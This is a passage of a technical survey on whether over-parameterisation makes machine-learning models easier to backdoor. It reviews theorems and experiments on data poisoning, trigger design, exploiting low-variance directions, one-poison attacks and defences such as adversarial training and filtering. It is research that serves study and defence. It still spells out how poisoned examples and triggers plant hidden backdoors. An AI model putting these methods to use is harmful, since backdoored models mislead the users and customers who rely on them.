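where γ is the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the closest ordinary input. The reason is that a random direction in a space of many dimensions has only a small component in any particular few of them. If data fill 10 of 1,000 dimensions, a random trigger of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.1 in the dimensions the data use. With a margin of 0.2, this can't push an ordinary input across the true boundary. Almost all of the trigger lies in directions that the data leave free. This is the paper's best support for the idea that over-parameterisation makes attacks easier, and it concerns dimensions that the data don't use.

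A model can have many parameters and still have no memorisation capacity. Manoj and Blum give the example of linear classifiers with boundaries through the origin. The data can appear anywhere in a solid convex region except exactly on the true boundary, and the trigger can't move an input out of this region. If two of these classifiers differ, they disagree on a wedge of the region, and some ordinary inputs fall in that wedge. So no classifier can agree with the correct one on all ordinary data and disagree with it elsewhere, and the memorisation capacity is zero. This holds even with a million dimensions and a million weights, when the VC dimension is also a million.

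Data that vary in every dimension can still leave room for a backdoor if they don't reach every place where a trigger could put an input. Suppose that *x*₃ in the earlier example varies between −0.01 and 0.01 instead of always being 0. The data now vary in all three dimensions, so *d* − *s* is zero. But the weights (1, 0, 1) still classify every clean input correctly, because noise of 0.01 can't change the sign of an *x*₁ that is at least 0.2 away from zero. They also still classify every triggered negative input as positive. The capacity is therefore at least one, so *d* − *s* can considerably underestimate it. This seems relevant to photographs, where sensor noise probably makes every pixel vary a little.

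The exact definition can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose that one ordinary input in a million falls at random anywhere in a large box that includes the triggered inputs, while the rest are as before. Ordinary data now thinly cover the whole box, so the capacity is zero. Yet a classifier with weights (1, 0, 1) would be wrong on at most one ordinary input in a million, too few for any customer to notice. This is consistent with the theorem, because its attacker has to succeed against a learner with unlimited clean data. Such a learner would eventually see correctly labelled inputs in the region where triggered inputs fall, but a learner with 50,000 examples probably would not.

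Manoj and Blum also give an example of a class with spare capacity on data that fill the whole space. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier in the class may switch between the two labels up to *d* times along the line. If the correct classifier switches *s* times, the memorisation capacity is at least (*d* − *s*)/2, rounded down. For example, suppose the correct label changes once, at 0.5, and the learner may use up to five switches. It can mislabel the single points 0.2 and 0.7 by switching at each point and switching back immediately after. This uses all five switches, and clean accuracy is unaffected because a random input has zero probability of being exactly 0.2 or 0.7.

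A trigger that exploits this example would be odd, because it would have to turn every input of one class into one of a few exact numbers. That erases nearly everything about the original input, whereas a sticker leaves most of a street sign visible. But the example shows that a model can have spare capacity even when the data leave no dimension unused. The extra switches are comparable to the flexibility that let Zhang and colleagues' networks fit random labels.

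The capacity also depends on which triggers the attacker can use. In the three-coordinate example, suppose the attacker can only set *x*₂ to 0.5. Clean inputs with *x*₂ on either side of 0.5 already determine how a linear classifier must label the triggered inputs, so the attack fails. The model has the same three weights and could still learn a backdoor that uses *x*₃, but this attacker can't change *x*₃.

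### From the theorem to deep networks

The theorem shows that a backdoored solution exists and that minimising training error can lead to it. It doesn't describe gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains deep networks. Gradient descent may reach some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well, and may never reach a particular solution that the class contains. Manoj and Blum acknowledge that standard VC-dimension arguments don't explain why neural networks generalise, and cite Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment.

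The number of poisoned examples in the theorem doesn't depend on the number of clean ones. An attacker can therefore succeed with a vanishingly small poison fraction as the clean dataset grows, provided that the absolute number of poisoned examples is large enough. (Experiments on language models, discussed below, test whether this happens in practice.)

But the number of poisoned examples required does rise with the VC dimension. Taken literally, this would mean that richer models, which have more room for a backdoor, need more poisoned examples before the attack is certain to work. This is because the guarantee covers every classifier that fits the training set. A rich class may contain classifiers that fit the poisoned examples one by one, as a network fits random labels, without learning the trigger rule. The attacker needs enough poisoned examples to rule these classifiers out. A real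 training procedure might rarely produce them, in which case the attacker would need far fewer poisoned examples.

The guarantee can be very loose. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, so linear classifiers on them have a VC dimension of 3,073. Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 61,000 poisoned examples for a 95% attack success rate, more than the entire training set. Five hundred are plenty for the deep networks described earlier. The bound only shows that a given number is sufficient, so fewer may also work. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) identifies this reliance on a large fixed number of poisoned examples as a limitation and studies attacks that use just one.

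The theorem doesn't support a simple relationship between model size and vulnerability. Adding parameters can increase memorisation capacity, leave it at zero, or increase it in directions that the attacker can't use. Once the capacity is at least one, a single attack doesn't need more.

### A learner with a limit on its weights

A learner can sometimes defeat an attack without having fewer parameters. Manoj and Blum consider a linear learner that knows the margin γ of the clean data. It must give every training example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its label, using a weight vector no longer than 1/γ. For clean data, some weight vector always meets both conditions.

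Suppose the learner also fits the poisoned examples. Then some negative input scores −1 or lower without the trigger and 1 or higher with it, so adding the trigger raises the score by at least 2. But a trigger of length *L* can raise the score by at most *L* times the length of the weight vector. Since the weight vector's length is at most 1/γ, the increase is at most *L*/γ, so *L* must be at least 2γ. If the attacker can only use triggers no longer than γ, the learner will fail to fit a sufficiently poisoned training set, and this failure shows that something is wrong.

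The defence can also work against longer triggers. In the three-coordinate example, the margin is 0.2, so the weight vector can be at most 5 long. The clean inputs closest to the boundary have *x*₁ equal to 0.2 or −0.2, and the first weight has to be 5 to give them a score of 1 with the correct sign. The weight on *x*₃ must then be zero, even though the trigger has length 2, ten times the margin.

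Weight decay had a similar effect when it stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels. But the theorem's learner has an easier task than most, because it is given the margin in advance and the clean data are guaranteed to allow a perfect fit. With real data, a few accidental labelling mistakes could trigger the same alarm.

### Detecting poison with adversarial training

For more general models, Manoj and Blum suggest adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst possible small changes to each example. They define the robust loss as the share of examples that a classifier gets wrong when an adversary may apply any allowed patch. They assume the learner knows which patches are allowed but not which one the attacker used.

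Clean and poisoned examples conflict when the learner minimises this loss. A robust classifier has to label a clean training image of a frog "frog" with or without a red square, but a poisoned frog with a red square is labelled "airplane". No classifier can fit both across the dataset, so the robust loss stays high when many examples are poisoned. Manoj and Blum prove that, given enough clean examples and a robust loss that isn't too complex to estimate from a sample, the learner either gets a classifier that resists the backdoor or finds that the training set is corrupted.

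They tried this on MNIST with a small convolutional network and a faint "X" in the top-left corner as the trigger. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and adversarial training covered changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, a range that included the trigger. The table gives their results with 0 as the target digit.

| Poison fraction | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
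| Attack success, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Robust loss on training data, adversarial training | 9% | 13% | 24% | 27% | 41% |
| Ordinary error on training data, adversarial training | 2% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Error on clean test data, adversarial training | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

Results for the other nine target digits were similar. Attack success under adversarial training was at most 2% at poison fractions of 20% or less, and between 3% and 6% at a poison fraction of 30%. Ordinary training gave a network with 1% or 2% error on clean test data, so a customer who checked only that number would have accepted it.

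With adversarial training, the training errors in the table are close to the 2% error on unpoisoned data plus the poison fraction, which suggests that the network fitted almost none of the poisoned examples. An ordinarily trained network with the same architecture learned the backdoor every time, so the number of parameters can't explain the difference. The feature explanation accounts for it easily, because a pattern that an adversary can add or remove at will is no longer a reliable guide to the label. But the result doesn't rule out the capacity explanation, since resisting adversarial changes is a harder task and may use up the spare capacity.

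The robust loss is a less convincing detector at low poison fractions. It rose only from 9% to 13% when 5% of the training set was poisoned, and Manoj and Blum estimated it from samples of 5,000 images, with a possible error of about two percentage points. A defender with no clean dataset for comparison might miss the rise, although that wouldn't have mattered in this trial because the backdoor had failed. The larger limitation is that the defender trained against a family of changes that contained the trigger. The trial doesn't show what would happen with a trigger outside that family, such as a bright sticker.

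### Filtering and robust learning

Most defences against poisoned data try to find the poisoned examples and delete them. Manoj and Blum show that, in their setting, any training method that resists backdoors without this step would also provide a way to find the poisoned examples.

If a filter removes enough of the poison and keeps nearly all the clean examples, adversarial training on what remains gives a robust classifier. Conversely, someone with a learning method that is robust even when the training set contains poison can use it to filter the data. They can split the training set randomly into halves, train one classifier on each half, and run each classifier on the other half. A robust classifier labels a poisoned image of a frog "frog", which conflicts with its training label of "airplane". Deleting every example with such a conflict removes most of the poison and only a small share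 of the clean data.

The two directions of the proof don't match exactly. To filter a training set with a given poison fraction, the robust learning method has to tolerate twice that fraction, a gap that Manoj and Blum attribute to their analysis. The equivalence also doesn't account for computing time. It carries over to efficient algorithms only when the robust loss can be minimised efficiently, as it can for some linear classifiers.

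The result allows a defence to work without deleting data, but implies that any such defence has enough information to identify most of the poisoned examples.

### VC dimension and backdoors without poisoned data

An attacker who controls the finished model can insert a backdoor without poisoning the training data. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this case as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and a function *f* from a fixed class. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces *f* with another function from the class that gives a different output on the trigger but differs from *f* on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender sees, with equal probability, either the original function with a random input or the backdoored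 function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger is random because, if the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles and the defender would have no way to tell which was which. The defender judges one input at a time because researchers had already constructed backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model alone can detect.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning depends almost entirely on the VC dimension. If it is *d*, Christiano and colleagues prove that

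$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\,1-15\,d\,\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;\text{best chance of winning}\;\le\;\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\,1-\tfrac12(d-1)\,\varepsilon\big)$$

So the defender can be nearly certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. If the VC dimension is 1,001, an attacker who may change one output in a thousand can reduce the defender to guessing. If the attacker may change only one in a million, the defender can win at least 98% of the time.

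The attacker uses *d* points that the class can label in every possible way, and changes only the trigger's label. Since the class contains every labelling, the altered function looks no more unusual than the original. The defender relearns the function from a small sample of its own outputs and predicts the label of the suspicious input. The sample must be small enough that it probably misses the inputs where the backdoored function differs from the original. The defender repeats this many times with new samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the function's actual output.

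This procedure takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is possible for any class that is efficiently learnable from examples. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, efficient defence is impossible for the class of all reasonably small circuits, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

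Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and ends at a leaf, which gives the output. When all inputs are equally likely, a change that affects very few of them has to involve a leaf many tests deep, and in a tree of limited size ordinary inputs rarely reach such a leaf. The defender therefore only has to check the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches.

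Both theorems give the attacker more scope in a richer class, but they use different measures of richness. Memorisation capacity depends on the data and the triggers, and it counts only changes that do not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the data, the trigger is itself an ordinary input, and the backdoor may slightly reduce accuracy. VC dimension suits that worst case because it does not depend on which inputs occur. Zhang and colleagues' two-layer networks can fit any labelling of 50,000 distinct images, so their VC dimension is at least 50,000. If an attacker chose the data and could change just one output in 50,000, even a defender with unlimited computing time would do barely better than guessing.

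## Linear models: how dimension changes the cost of an attack

Manoj and Blum's theorem establishes whether a backdoor is possible, but gives only a loose idea of what the attacker needs. For linear models, researchers can calculate more closely how many poisoned examples or how strong a trigger an attack requires. A linear model has one weight for each number in its input, so its parameter count equals the dimension of its data. If over-parameterisation makes backdoors easy, the attacker should need fewer poisoned examples or a weaker trigger as the dimension rises relative to the number of training examples.

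### Why honest examples lose influence

During training, each example pushes the weights in the direction that reduces the model's error on that example. In linear and logistic regression, this push always lies along the example's input vector. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) shows that because ordinary training averages these pushes, a single poisoned example of unrestricted size can make any chosen set of weights the end point of training, whatever the dimension. The poisoned example only has to cancel the combined push of the honest (unpoisoned) examples at those weights.

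Robust averaging is meant to prevent this. The clipped mean shortens every push above a certain length before averaging. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the pushes. With either method, a minority of poisoned examples can't move the result of a training step arbitrarily far. Hoang proves that they can still control the trained model if there are enough dimensions. With *H* honest examples, *P* poisoned ones and *D* parameters, the condition is

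$$D\;\ge\;\frac{169\,H^2}{P^2}$$

For any target weights, with probability at least 1 − 2/*D*, some set of *P* poisoned examples then makes the target a stationary point, where the combined push is zero.

The reason, as with Manoj and Blum's random triggers, is that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other. The squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so with *D* components a typical one is about 1/√*D*, or 0.001 in a million dimensions. An honest push in a random direction therefore moves the weights very little in the direction they should go. Most of the push is perpendicular to that direction, and the perpendicular parts from different examples largely cancel out. If robust averaging limits each push to length 1, *H* honest pushes add up to a vector no longer than about 13*H*/√*D*. The *P* poisoned pushes can all point the same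 way, giving a total length of *P*. They match the honest total when *P* is at least 13*H*/√*D*. Squaring this gives the condition above.

With 100 honest examples for every poisoned one, the threshold is 169 × 100², or 1.69 million parameters. The square root of 1.69 million is 1,300, so each honest example contributes at most 13/1,300, or 0.01, and it takes 100 of them to balance one poisoned example. In a space with 100 times as many dimensions, it would take 1,000 honest examples.

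### What the theorem assumes

Hoang's result is about control of the whole model. The target weights could contain a backdoor and otherwise work well, but they could also be useless. The theorem doesn't show that backdoors are especially easy to create.

This analysis assumes that honest inputs are isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction. Photographs are not isotropic, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and most of the variation lies in relatively few directions. The pushes from honest inputs would then overlap more and cancel less.

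The poisoners can also choose their inputs freely. Hoang estimates that attackers who can only change labels do √*D* times less harm. In linear regression with the geometric median, however, poisoners need to choose only the labels, and their inputs can follow the same distribution as honest ones. Training would stop at a stationary point if it got there, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will get there.

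The theorem's most important assumption here is that *H*, the number of honest examples, is at least 6,272 *D* ln *D*. For 1.69 million parameters, that is about 150 billion examples, or 90,000 per parameter, whereas an over-parameterised model has more parameters than examples. Hoang notes that the proof can be adapted to smaller datasets, where the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with the square root of *H* ln *D*. But the constants are large, and for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 the number needed would exceed the whole training set. The theorem is therefore about models with many dimensions, whether or not they have more parameters than data.

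### Experiments with fewer dimensions

If extra dimensions help poisoners, discarding some should help the defender. Hoang tested this on synthetic data with 5,000 honest examples, keeping only the first *d* coordinates of each input. Later coordinates had smaller true weights, so the discarded ones were the least informative.

These experiments used two other robust averages, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, with which an attacker can't in general take total control of the model. As *d* rose, the error fell at first because the model could use more of the signal. The error then rose until the model was worse than one with all its weights at zero. With the trimmed mean, two poisoned examples out of 5,002 were enough to seriously damage linear regression. The best value of *d* fell as the number of poisoned examples rose.

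In these experiments, as in the theorem, removing a parameter also removes part of the input. Hoang varied the number of parameters without changing the images by passing each image through *d* fixed random features and training a linear classifier on the results. He used MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The error was again U-shaped, and large models did very poorly even when at most 1% of the data was poisoned.

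This looks like good evidence that parameters themselves create the weakness, but the attack was unrealistic in that Hoang inserted false gradients directly into training instead of poisoned images. A false gradient can point anywhere in a space that grows with the model, whereas a poisoned image still has only 784 pixels and may not be able to produce the same gradient. The experiments also measured damage to ordinary performance, which a backdoor attacker wants to avoid.

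### A single poisoned example

Without robust averaging, an attacker can use one large example instead of many small ones. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* proves that this can work even if the attacker has seen none of the training data. However, the attacker needs to know the size of the training set, the largest length *R* of a clean input, the training method and the range of the model's outputs.

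For linear classification, the learner chooses weights *w* to minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+K\sum_i\max\big(0,\;1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i\big)$$

The first term penalises large weights, and *K* sets how much training errors matter in comparison. An example stops affecting the weights once its score has the same sign as its label and a magnitude above 1. The attacker adds one example of length *r* in a random direction, with the target label.

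In a high-dimensional space, this direction is probably almost at right angles to every clean input. Suppose the cosine of the angle is never more than τ in size. While the poisoned example's score is below 1, its own push contributes *Kr*² to that score. The *n* clean examples can reduce it by at most *Kn*τ*Rr*. The score must therefore reach 1 if *r*² − *n*τ*Rr* is at least 1/*K*, which means

$$r\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+4/K}\Big)$$

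The trigger is a multiple of the poisoned example, large enough to outweigh the score of any clean input.

The required length grows with the training set. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, very likely no cosine exceeds 0.1, in which case the poisoned example would have to be about 5,000 times as long as the longest clean image. More dimensions help the attacker because τ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the dimension, so four times as many dimensions would halve the required length. Hoang's theorem has the same trade-off, apart from a logarithmic factor. The clean data's resistance is proportional to the number of examples divided by the square root of the dimension, and the attacker overcomes it with one long example or many short ones.

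In practice, much shorter examples were enough. The experiments covered seven datasets, including CIFAR-10 sorted into vehicles and animals. With one poisoned example, the attack succeeded every time on all the classification tasks. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, although the trigger was about four times as long. Performance on clean data fell modestly in some cases. The paper doesn't study whether a defender could detect the attack, and an input thousands of times longer than any other would be easy to find.

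A similar theorem holds for networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. It requires very wide layers and weights that stay close to their random starting values. The proof uses the width to keep track of angles from layer to layer, so it doesn't show that a narrow network would be safe.

### Directions that clean data do not use

The dependence on *n* disappears if the attacker knows a direction in which all clean inputs are zero. Then τ is zero and the example only has to be longer than 1/√*K*. The outermost pixels of an MNIST image, which are black in every digit, provide such directions.

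The third coordinate in the earlier example, *x*₃, is another. Suppose *K* is 1 and the attacker adds one example, (0, 0, 2), with label +1. The example must score 1, and the penalty keeps the third weight as small as possible, so that weight becomes 0.5. The first two weights don't change, because the poisoned example is zero in those coordinates and each weight is penalised separately. Clean inputs have *x*₃ = 0, so the backdoored model gives each of them the same score as the clean model does. In a test with an added coordinate that was always zero in clean data, the two models' predictions on 100 test inputs matched to two decimal places.

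Manoj and Blum's bound required thousands of poisoned examples, but one is enough here because the penalty on large weights determines which classifier the learner chooses.

This is the clearest case of spare capacity in the technical sense. It doesn't depend on having more parameters than data, because the edge pixels would still be black if MNIST had a million more digits.

### Why a stronger trigger can backfire

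Most directions are neither completely unused nor as variable as the rest. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) calculates what happens in these intermediate cases. In its model, clean data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class, centred on opposite points. The attacker takes some examples from the negative class, adds a trigger of strength α in a fixed direction *v*, and changes their labels to positive. The trigger's strength at test time is fixed, because an attacker who can freely edit training data may still have to use a small sticker on a real sign.

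The quantity of interest is the alignment *h*, which is how much weight the trained model gives to the trigger direction. For squared error, and a trigger nearly at right angles to the difference between the classes, the formula is

$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2}$$

where *A*, *B* and *C* are positive numbers that depend on the data, the poison fraction and the penalty on large weights. The alignment is highest at α = √(*B*/*C*) and then falls towards zero. The table shows the result for made-up values *A* = 3, *B* = 2 and *C* = 2.

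| Trigger strength in training | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment *h* | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Score added by the training trigger | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| Score added by a test trigger of strength 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

A very faint trigger barely separates the poisoned examples from clean ones, so the model learns little from it. A very strong trigger makes them so distinctive that a small weight is enough to give them the attacker's label, so training does not increase the weight further. That small weight has little effect when the test trigger is weaker. The peak therefore depends on the limit on trigger strength at test time. If the attacker could use the same strength in testing as in training, the added score would keep rising, as in the third row.

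Flynn and colleagues prove that the alignment also peaks for logistic regression and similar methods. They find that clean accuracy also rises with training strength, because poisoned examples that are easy to fit interfere less with learning the real classes.

### Why low-variance directions are cheapest

For a trigger of a given strength, the formula gives the highest alignment in the direction where clean data vary least. If clean data have variance *s*² in the trigger direction, *A* and *C* are both proportional to

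$$g=\frac{1}{\lambda+\tau s^2}$$

where λ is the penalty on large weights and τ is now a positive number determined by the data and the penalty. Any weight on the trigger direction adds that direction's natural variation to the score of every clean input. If the variation is large, the weight causes errors on clean data and training keeps it small. If the variation is close to zero, only the penalty holds the weight down.

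In the made-up example, making *g* ten times larger raises *A* to 30 and *C* to 20. At a training strength of 0.5, the alignment rises from 0.60 to 2.14, and the best training strength falls from 1 to about 0.32. An unused direction is the limiting case, where the variance is zero.

Directions in which clean images hardly differ are therefore nearly as useful to an attacker as unused ones, even if sensor noise leaves no direction completely unused. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* summarises earlier statistical work that also found the direction of smallest variance to be the most effective for an attack when the data are normally distributed.

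### The ResNet-18 runs

Flynn and colleagues looked for the same patterns in ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers. They trained it to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, with a poison fraction of 5%, and repeated each experiment 25 times with different splits of the data. The trigger brightened a two-by-two patch in the corner. They trained with 20 trigger strengths between 0 and 1.5 and always tested at 0.5, which raises each colour value in the patch by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

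Clean accuracy rose with training strength, while the attack success rate peaked and then declined. In another set of runs, the strength was fixed at 0.5 and the patch was replaced with patterns spread over the whole image, chosen by how much clean images vary along them. The attack worked best with patterns along which clean images vary little.

The theory doesn't cover deep networks, so this agreement is encouraging. It also fits the feature explanation's prediction that a trigger's strength affects how well a network learns it. But the runs used one architecture and two classes, and didn't vary network size.

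### More parameters than examples

The peak in alignment doesn't require over-parameterisation. Flynn and colleagues plotted their predictions for ratios of dimension to sample size of 0.20, 0.50, 1.05 and 1.10. The alignment peaks in all four cases, including the first two, which have more examples than parameters. It also peaks in the infinite-data limit, where the ratio is zero.

Their formula even implies that, if clean data vary equally in all directions and the penalty stays the same, raising the ratio lowers the alignment at every training strength. This works against the attacker, but alignment alone doesn't determine the attack success rate, which also depends on how well the model separates the real classes and how noisy its scores are.

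The noise does depend on the ratio. A model trained on limited data picks up accidental patterns in its training set, and these add random variation to its scores on new inputs. For logistic regression on the airplane and automobile images, with a ratio of 0.32, this noise accounted for about 20% of the variance in the scores, while the trigger direction accounted for less than 0.5%. The noise is also why clean accuracy can rise with trigger strength, an effect that disappears with unlimited data.

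Granziol and Flynn's earlier paper, *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025), studied a simpler case in which clean inputs are pure noise and their labels are unrelated to them. With almost no penalty and fewer dimensions than examples, the trigger's average effect on the score doesn't depend on the ratio *c* of dimension to sample size. But the variance of the scores is roughly *c*/(1 − *c*), which rises from 0.11 at a ratio of 0.1 to 1 at 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. The same trigger therefore changes fewer predictions as the number of dimensions approaches the number of examples.

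They also found that a stronger penalty on large weights tended to make the attack more effective, at a ratio typical of MNIST and a poison fraction of about 1%. They report the same tendency on CIFAR-10. A simple capacity explanation would predict the opposite, because such penalties reduced AlexNet's capacity to fit random labels. A likely reason is that the penalty suppresses accidental patterns more than it suppresses the trigger, which is the same in every poisoned example.

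If a training set has fewer examples than dimensions, the examples don't vary in some directions. For example, a thousand images in a 1,100-dimensional space leave at least 100 directions with no variation. During training, they are indistinguishable from the black edge pixels of MNIST. But if the data are isotropic, new clean images will vary in these directions, and any weight the model has put there will add noise to its predictions. These directions are therefore less useful for a backdoor than those in which clean images never vary, which exist however large the training set is.

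In linear models, the attacker benefits from directions in which clean data vary little or not at all, and the ratio of parameters to examples is a poor measure of how many such directions exist. This supports the weak form of the capacity explanation but not the claim that surplus parameters are the cause. Deep networks might be different because, unlike linear models with fixed inputs, they can add and reshape features. Extra neurons can respond to patterns that clean images rarely contain, which creates new low-variance directions inside the network. Training can also reshape these internal features around the trigger, which Seddik and Seddik found makes weak triggers easier to learn.

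## Varying the capacity of image and text classifiers

An obvious way to find out whether surplus parameters matter in deep networks is to plant the same backdoor in networks of different sizes. Several groups did this between 2020 and 2023, using image and text classifiers that are small by current standards, and most of them found larger networks easier to backdoor. (Comparisons of generative language models follow in the next section.)

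These results are hard to interpret because network size rarely changes alone. A smaller network is usually worse at its ordinary task, may learn more slowly, and often has a different design. Other experiments from the same years left the network unchanged and restricted its training.

### Image-caption models of three sizes

Some image models learn from captioned photographs instead of labels. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network does the same for the caption. Training moves the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart. To classify a new photograph, the user checks which of several descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog", has the embedding closest to the photograph's.

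In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) backdoored contrastive image-text models by pasting a small checkerboard patch onto images and pairing those images with captions about the target class. Poisoning 300 of three million pairs (0.01%) gave an attack success rate of 50%.

To measure attack success they trained 32 models at each of three poison fractions, which took about 10,000 hours of GPU time. For further comparisons they used a cheaper measure, the backdoor z-score, with eight models per setting. It compares how similar two random images *u* and *v* look to the model with and without the trigger *t*:

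$$z=\frac{\text{mean sim}(u+t,\,v+t)\;-\;\text{mean sim}(u,\,v)}{\text{standard deviation of sim}(u,\,v)}$$

In one backdoored model, pairs of ordinary images had an average similarity of 0.1, and pairs of patched images averaged 0.78. Carlini and Terzis give this difference a score of five standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14. (Their printed formula divides by the variance, but that would give about 37, so they presumably meant the standard deviation.) A high score means that the patch dominates the embedding whatever else is in the picture. The score doesn't measure whether the shared embedding is close to the attacker's class, but they found that images with similar embeddings are much more likely to get the same label.

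They then shrank the model. The second column of the table divides the number of parameters by the three million training pairs.

| Parameters | Parameters per pair | Backdoor z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.3 | Never successfully backdoored |
| 5 million | 1.7 | Sometimes 0.3, sometimes 5.4 |
| 30 million | 10 | Always between 5.1 and 5.9 |

Carlini and Terzis concluded that the attack consistently succeeds when the model has enough capacity. By a simple count, only the smallest model has fewer parameters than training examples, so the results seem to support the idea that over-parameterisation makes backdoors possible.

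Another of their experiments makes the ratio of parameters to data a less likely cause. They kept the large model and 300 poisoned examples but cut the training set from three million pairs to as few as 50,000. This raised the ratio from about 10 to nearly 600, and the poison fraction from 0.01% to 0.6%. Both changes might have helped the attacker, but the strength of the backdoor hardly changed, though it may already have been close to its maximum. Training the 1-million-parameter model on 50,000 pairs, which would give it 20 parameters per pair, would have been more informative. If it still resisted the backdoor, the ratio could not be the reason.

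A shortage of storage space also doesn't explain the 5-million-parameter results well. When a model of this size learned the trigger, it scored 5.4, as high as the largest models, so it had room for a full-strength backdoor. Random differences between training runs seem to have determined whether it learned one. Even 1 million parameters should be plenty for storage, since a filter that detects a particular 16-by-16 colour patch needs only 768 weights. Chen and colleagues' heavily pruned networks also kept their backdoors with very few weights. The smallest model therefore probably failed to learn the rule for some reason other than lack of space.

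Carlini and Terzis note that their larger models were also more accurate. A small model that has failed to learn many real objects may fail to learn a rare patch for the same reason, without having any special resistance to backdoors. Testing this would require adding a harmless pattern as rare as the trigger and seeing whether small models miss it too. The z-score may also exaggerate the gap between sizes, because it measures each model against its own clean images. If a weak model's similarities between ordinary images vary more, its standard deviation is larger and its z-score smaller.

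### Thin networks in federated learning

In federated learning, many users train copies of a shared model on their own data, and a server averages the copies. An attacker can join as one of the users. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) studied backdoors triggered by a rare kind of real input instead of a stamped pattern in this setting. Their attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes "truck" for the image classifier, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos "negative" for the text classifier.

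Wang and colleagues pointed out that earlier work had suggested, without evidence, that excess capacity could help such attackers. They tested this by varying the width of a nine-layer image network. Halving the width removes roughly three quarters of the weights in most layers, because each layer then has half as many inputs and outputs. The backdoor was easier to insert in a wide network than in the thin one. For tweets, they used a network that reads one word at a time, with 25, 50, 100 or 200 numbers representing each word and the same number representing the network's memory. The attack worked easily with 100 or 200 numbers and became harder below that. In both experiments, the smaller models were also less accurate on the ordinary task.

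They also proved a theorem in which width matters directly. It concerns an attacker who edits the weights *W* of one layer in a fully connected network. For each training example *i*, the layer receives a vector *x*ᵢ of *d* numbers. The attacker looks for a change Δ to the weights such that

$$\Delta x_i=0\ \text{ for clean examples},\qquad \Delta x_j=We_j\ \text{ for backdoor examples}$$

where *e*ⱼ is the amount by which a small, carefully chosen change to input *j* would alter what the layer receives. The first condition leaves the output on every clean example exactly as it was. The second makes the unaltered backdoor input produce the same output as the altered one, which the network already misclassifies in the way the attacker wants.

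A suitable Δ exists if the vectors *x* are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the weights in each layer have norm at most 1, the required change is no larger than

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of backdoor examples and ε limits the size of the small input changes. The number ρ measures how far the vectors are from being dependent. If some of them nearly coincide with combinations of others, ρ is close to zero and the attacker may need a very large change.

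More than *d* vectors in *d* dimensions can't be linearly independent, so the theorem applies only if the layer is at least as wide as the total number of clean and backdoor examples. Linear models have similar spare capacity when they have more dimensions than training examples. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the last layer of Wang and colleagues' network for it has only 512 inputs, so the theorem can't explain why their thin network resisted the attack.

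There are at least two other possible explanations. One is that Southwest planes are much harder to recognise than a red square. The network has to tell them apart from other airplanes in pictures 32 pixels wide, and a thin network may not detect the difference well enough to treat them as a separate case.

Another possible explanation concerns the honest users, who keep training the model between attacks. In a small network, the weights that recognise Southwest planes probably also do more to classify other images, so honest updates would disturb them more often. This would support a version of the capacity explanation in which spare capacity protects a backdoor from later changes. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how quickly the backdoor faded in networks of different widths, so their results can't distinguish slower learning from faster forgetting.

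### Four pretrained architectures

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), trained more than 11,000 backdoored models to find out which properties of triggers and networks matter most. They compared four well-known image networks, pretrained on ImageNet and retrained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They poisoned 0.5% to 2% of the training data.

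Of the four networks, VGG-19 was usually the easiest to backdoor and AlexNet the hardest. VGG-19 also has the most neurons, and one of the study's main findings is that large models are more vulnerable because they can learn complex patterns from a few examples.

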